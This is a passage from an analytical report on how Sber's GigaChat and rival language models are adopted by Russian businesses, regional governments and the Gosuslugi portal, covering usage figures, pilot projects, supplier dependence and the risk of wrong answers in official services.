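| December 2025 | Herman Gref | 96% | Corporate clients using loan services who had received an individual loan offer |
| August 2026 | Sber's Urals bank | more than 40 | Proposals from the Sinara hackathon |
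| November 2026 | Sber | more than 2,000 | Companies using GigaCowork |

Only the last figure counts outside companies that use a Sber AI product. It may include companies that are trying the platform with a few employees as well as those that rely on it daily. It is not the number of companies that pay for GigaChat's API, and none of the four figures counts registered developers, requests or users of the GigaChat assistant.

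Figures like the 96% can easily mislead. A company can be counted in the 96% without using any AI itself, because an AI assistant at Sber prepares the loan offers.

### Which models Russian companies use

Cloud platforms provide some of the best evidence on the wider market because they can measure how many tokens each model processes. Yandex AI Studio, which offers businesses Yandex's models and others, released its figures for the first half of 2026, according to Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026), which summarises a report in Коммерсантъ.

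| Model family | Share of tokens on Yandex AI Studio |
|---|---|
| Yandex's own models | 54% |
| Qwen (Alibaba, China) | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 13.5% |
| GPT-OSS (OpenAI, US) | 7.5% |

Even on Yandex's own platform, nearly half the tokens went to other developers' models. Use of Chinese models there grew more than fivefold in a year. On MWS Cloud, owned by the telecoms company MTS, use of Chinese models was 11 times as high in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025.

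Cloud.ru would be a better guide to demand for GigaChat, because it sells GigaChat alongside competing models. It told Коммерсантъ that total token use had grown 18-fold in less than eight months and that Chinese models made up "a significant portion" of demand, but it gave no exact shares. According to Meduza, Cloud.ru was part of Sber's ecosystem only until 2022. Customers who need to know whether it counts as a Sber company, for instance because of the FSTEC rule on restricted records, would have to check who owns it now.

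A model's share of tokens also differs from the share of companies that use it. Nodul estimates that two to six developers with coding agents use as many tokens as a help desk that handles 10,000 requests a day. A model that is popular with programmers can therefore have a large share of tokens but relatively few customers.

Yandex's assistant Alisa AI leads among the general public, with a 67% share in the first quarter of 2026, followed by DeepSeek with 29% and ChatGPT with 7%, according to www1.ru's *Yandex's AI surpassed ChatGPT and DeepSeek in popularity in Russia* (2026), which reports data from the mobile operator Beeline. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some people use several services. GigaChat is not in the top three, so if Beeline counted it, its share was no higher than ChatGPT's. These figures are weak evidence of what businesses use, since a company may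 choose a model for its price or for where it can run.

Surveys differ widely on how common AI is in companies. HSE University's *Распространение ИИ в организациях разной величины* (2026) found that 4.8% of the Russian organisations it surveyed use AI, compared with 14.9% of those with more than 500 employees. Strategy Partners reports that 97% of companies are introducing AI, but fewer than 15% have it in full operation. The two surveys probably covered different kinds of organisation, and "introducing" can include a small trial. Strategy Partners also may not be independent of Sber.

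In a survey that www1.ru (2026) reported in March, about 90% of companies' AI projects were still pilots, had changed direction or had closed. Companies ended 30–40% of pilots early because the pilots did not bring the expected financial benefit. The main cause was that the model was not properly connected to the systems employees work in, such as customer records and document management. Some companies had also chosen projects more for publicity than for practical use.

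That finding is relevant to Sinara's 40 proposals. The data assistant, for example, would need access to production, warehouse and financial records, which the factories may keep in separate systems. Connecting those systems could take much longer than the hackathon did, whichever model Sinara uses.

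## Use by regional and federal government

In 2026 Sber announced a series of AI agreements with Russian regions and public bodies. An agreement records only what the parties intend to do. The table shows whether each project was last reported as an agreement, a pilot or a service in operation.

| Project | Stage | Date of report | Does it use GigaChat? |
|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg: assistant for utility bills | Pilot | December 2026 | Yes |
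| St Petersburg: monitoring of airport staff | Agreement | June 2026 | Planned |
| Bryansk: doctor's assistant and family services chatbot | Operation | July 2026 | Unclear |
| Leningrad region: farm management | Agreement to run a pilot | September 2026 | Unclear |
| Samara: training and joint projects | Agreement | July 2026 | Unclear |
| Russian Maritime Register of Shipping | Agreement | June 2026 | Planned |
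| Gosuslugi: Robot Max | Operation | September 2026 | Unclear |
| Gosuslugi: national AI assistant | Prototype in development | June 2026 | Unclear |

### St Petersburg's utility bills

In June 2026 Sber signed an agreement with St Petersburg's billing centre and housing committee to introduce GigaChat-based tools in housing and utilities, CNews reported. On 3 December that year, the billing centre launched a GigaChat assistant that explains utility bills to residents, according to Piter.tv's *ЕИРЦ Петербурга запустил ИИ-помощника для проверки квитанций за ЖКУ* (2026).

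Residents reach the assistant through the centre's chatbot in MAX, a Russian messaging app. They enter their account number and the billing period, then ask a question in their own words. The assistant explains how the centre calculated the charge for each service. It can also compare two periods and show why the bill changed. The chatbot has other functions that do not need a language model, such as paying bills and sending meter readings.

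The assistant is still in test mode, and the centre plans to improve it using residents' feedback. The assistant could eventually serve the households and other customers who hold the more than 2.8 million accounts in the city's billing system.

Feedback will help the centre find confusing answers, but it is less useful for finding wrong ones. People who ask about a bill usually can't work it out themselves, so they may not notice a mistake. The centre should also consider how it confirms who is asking. Account numbers appear on paper bills, so a number alone would not prove that the person is entitled to see the account.

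The cost of the model is unlikely to be an obstacle. If every account holder asked one question a month, each as long as the help desk requests in the earlier example, the tokens would cost about 940,000 roubles a month at Cloud.ru's July price for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra. The centre's terms may differ.

### Other agreements in St Petersburg

Also in June, Sber signed an agreement with the city government and the company that runs Pulkovo airport. The agreement includes GigaChat-based tools to monitor the mental and emotional state of airport staff, according to Piter.tv's *Сбер поможет компаниям и целым регионам Северо-Запада развивать цифровые сервисы* (2026). The stated aims are to improve working processes and safety.

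This use is much more sensitive than explaining a bill. GigaChat could work from a short questionnaire at the start of a shift or, far more intrusively, analyse what employees write and say during the day. A wrong result could also harm someone's career. Before a pilot begins, staff should know what the system collects, who sees the results and how to challenge them.

A third agreement, with the city's committee for industrial policy, is for Sber, the committee and local companies to share their experience of AI. It continues a partnership that began in 2024, according to Би-порт's *Сбер и Комитет по промышленной политике Петербурга договорились о сотрудничестве в сфере искусственного интеллекта* (2026).

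### Bryansk's working services

Bryansk, a region in western Russia, already has a digital assistant for doctors and a chatbot at its family services centre. RuNews24.ru's *Искусственный интеллект для Брянской области* (2026) reported in mid-July that the chatbot had handled more than 10,000 requests that year.

It is unclear whether either service runs on GigaChat. The article covers talks between the region's acting governor, Yegor Kovalchuk, and a Sber vice-president, Yevgeny Titov, on further use of AI. That suggests a link with Sber but does not show which model the services use. They may not use a language model at all, since a chatbot can choose from answers that staff wrote in advance, and software for doctors may rely on older kinds of AI.

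The 10,000 requests work out at about 50 a day, so people do use the chatbot, but the service is small. If it ran on GigaChat 3.5 Ultra and its requests were as long as the help desk's, the tokens for the whole period would have cost only about 3,400 roubles. The number of requests does not measure how many people got a correct answer or still had to visit the centre.

### Plans in the Leningrad region, Samara and elsewhere

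The Leningrad region, which surrounds St Petersburg but has its own government, signed an agreement with Sber in September 2026 to pilot generative AI in farming and food production. Sber told CNews that the project was the first of its kind in Russia, but being first to launch a trial is not evidence that the system works. The pilot will probably use GigaChat, though this is inferred from Sber's involvement.

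Samara's agreement is broader and less specific. Governor Vyacheslav Fedorishchev and Herman Gref signed it in Moscow on 28 July 2026. According to Время's *Вячеслав Федорищев и Герман Греф подписали соглашение о развитии искусственного интеллект в Самарской области* (2026), it provides for:

- joint working, expert and coordination groups
- conferences, exhibitions, seminars and hackathons
- Sber's help with teaching materials for schools and universities
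- training for residents in modern technology.

The two sides also plan to develop and use AI together in the region. Fedorishchev said he was confident the partnership would bring concrete, measurable results, but the announcement includes no targets. Gref said Samara had already used Sber's AI successfully, but he did not name the projects. He called the new work a task for years ahead.

CNews reported that Komi signed an agreement in June that aims to help officials handle citizens' requests faster, and that the Jewish Autonomous Region agreed in September to develop and test AI with Sber.

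Agreements like these are not purchases. Russian public bodies generally have to publish their contracts in the state procurement system, so a contract there is better evidence of a sale than a signing ceremony, and it should also show the price and what the buyer is getting. A region that starts with a free trial should ask for the full price before the trial begins, because it may have built its procedures around the product by the end.

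### The Maritime Register

At the federal level, the Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, which checks that ships meet technical and safety rules, has agreed to introduce Sber's AI, including GigaChat, in its operations and management. It signed the agreement in June 2026, according to Би-порт's *ГигаЧат выходит в море* (2026).

Sergei Kulikov, director general of the Register, said it had been testing AI tools for several years to find the most effective uses. He sees potential in connecting AI to the Register's digital services and using it to process and analyse large amounts of data and make forecasts. Alexei Ushenin, who heads Sber's St Petersburg branch, said the technology would free experts for more complex work.

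The risk depends on which tasks the Register chooses. If GigaChat helps a clerk find a rule, the clerk can read the rule before acting on it. A summary of an inspection report is harder to check, because a reader who relies on the summary won't notice a defect that the model left out.

### Gosuslugi and Robot Max

Gosuslugi reaches far more people than any regional service. Российская газета reported that Gosuslugi's monthly audience had grown to 96 million by September 2026. Its assistant, Robot Max, has been available for several years and is not connected with the MAX messaging app or the GigaChat model called MAX.

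In early 2024 the Ministry of Digital Development announced it would add a Russian-language model to Robot Max, which was then answering 1.5 million requests a day. The ministry gave YandexGPT and GigaChat as examples, according to Realnoe Vremya's *Ministry of Digital Development reveals details of neural network for State Services*. The model would use the portal's knowledge base to write short answers to specific questions, so that people could reach the service they needed in fewer steps.

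In February 2024 Anton Gorelkin, a member of parliament, said that the portal would use a Russian model and denied media reports suggesting that it would use ChatGPT. In June the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that the ministry was comparing models from Yandex and Sber in a closed test, www1.ru reported. He expected to present the results in September.

The ministry's plans have since become more ambitious. In October 2025 Shadayev said it was considering a national AI agent based on Gosuslugi, and in June 2026 he said it was already building a prototype. He told the St Petersburg International Economic Forum that he believed in "one button" that would take care of people's everyday needs. According to Interfax, he expects digital companies to compete strongly to provide it and thinks the state could act as a national intermediary. On the same day he called Yandex's Alisa the leading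 AI assistant in Russia.

Robot Max is also expanding. In September 2026 the deputy digital minister, Sergei Tsvetkov, set out the goals for the year, which appear in Российская газета's *На "Госуслугах" появятся ИИ-помощники и агенты* (2026):

- offer the 50 most popular services through a conversation
- answer questions on more than 500 new topics
- put Robot Max on 1,200 websites of federal and regional bodies, and pass people's enquiries to those bodies through it.

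These were goals, so they do not show how many of the 50 services or 1,200 websites were ready.

At Sber's AI Journey conference on 27 November 2026, Shadayev said that Gosuslugi could become a universal, "equidistant" agent, and that a national agent would exist. He argued that the portal has an advantage because it already has a lot of information about its users, Коммерсантъ reported.

None of these statements from 2025 and 2026 names the model behind Robot Max or the prototype. Either could use GigaChat, YandexGPT or both, and the ministry could also use different models for different tasks. The 2024 test shows only that GigaChat was a candidate.

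"Equidistant" suggests that the ministry does not want the national agent to favour any one technology company. Sber could still supply the model, but it also wants people to use its own GigaChat assistant, and a successful national agent would compete with that. Sber would then be a supplier with no direct contact with users, and the state would decide which services people see.

An agent that uses personal data from Gosuslugi would also need strict limits on who can see that data. If Sber supplied the model, FSTEC's order would probably require the ministry to run the model where Sber's staff could not access it.

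### The case for a Russian supplier

Officials argue that Russia needs AI it controls. At AI Journey on 26 November 2026, the day before Shadayev spoke, President Vladimir Putin called for wider use of Russian AI agents and "sovereign" models. The term usually means models that a country can develop and run without depending on foreign suppliers.

Others have made similar arguments about particular industries. Alexander Sitov, who heads St Petersburg's industrial policy committee, said that technological sovereignty requires a far-reaching transformation of industry, which needs intelligent systems for analysing data. Senator Artem Sheikin promised to expand the use of the best Russian AI in construction and housing, for tasks such as designing buildings and reviewing project documents, according to the Federation Council's *А. Шейкин: Будем масштабировать лучшие отечественные решения по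 применению искусственного интеллекта в строительстве и ЖКХ* (2026).

A public service that relied on a foreign model could lose access with little warning. Using a Russian model on Russian servers reduces that risk.

But this is a reason to choose a Russian supplier, not necessarily Sber. The ministry considered Yandex worth testing, and Putin proposed letting people choose between AI models in mobile and other operating systems. Public bodies could likewise test at least two models before they buy.

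GigaChat also depends on foreign technology. The hardware that Sber suggests for GigaChat 4 uses processors from Nvidia, an American company. The United States bans the export of Nvidia's advanced chips to Russia, so a public body that wants to run the flagship model itself may have more trouble getting the hardware than the model.

### Dependence on one bank

A region that adopts GigaChat may already depend on Sber in other ways. Sber has invested 82.9 billion roubles in Bryansk's economy, according to RuNews24.ru. In Samara, members of the regional government regularly train at Sber, and the governor thanked the bank for helping to improve public spaces, including the central square in Tolyatti.

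None of this is improper in itself, and a supplier that knows a region well may offer a better service. But these ties can make it harder for officials to criticise a weak product or give the contract to a competitor. A region could reduce this pressure by leaving the choice of model to people who do not deal with Sber's loans or sponsorship.

One possible reply is that the state controls Sber and can make it act in the public interest. This is more reassuring for the federal government than for a region, which has to rely on its contract if it disagrees with Sber about a price or a fault.

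Open weights are a better safeguard, because a public body could keep using GigaChat 4 even if Sber raised its prices or stopped selling access. A small region may not have the hardware and staff to run the model itself. A cheaper precaution is for the public body to keep control of the knowledge base, test questions and records of past conversations, so that another supplier can take over.

### Mistakes in official answers

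People have good reason to trust an official service, so if its answer gives the wrong deadline or leaves out a required document, someone may lose a payment they are entitled to. Sber's benefits adviser carries the same risk, but an error on Gosuslugi could affect many more people. If a language model wrote all the answers for Robot Max, the Gosuslugi assistant, and requests stayed at 1.5 million a day, a 1% error rate would mean 15,000 wrong answers daily.

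The ministry's plan to draw answers from the Gosuslugi knowledge base should help, because the model does not have to rely on its training. The model can still choose the wrong rule or miss an exception, and the knowledge base itself may be out of date. Robot Max can also bring in a human operator. This works well when someone notices a problem, but a user who receives a confident wrong answer may have no reason to ask for help.

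FSTEC's order requires public bodies to have a way to detect unreliable answers. Publishing the results would also be useful. The 2024 comparison of GigaChat and YandexGPT was a sensible way to choose a model, but the test was closed, so outsiders could not check the questions or the marking.

A basic evaluation can be inexpensive. If staff check 300 randomly chosen answers and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. They should check difficult cases separately, since a random sample will consist mostly of common questions.

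St Petersburg's billing assistant would be a good place to start automatic checks, because the centre already has the correct amounts. Its software could compare every figure with the bill before it sends the answer to the resident, so staff would need to check only the explanation.
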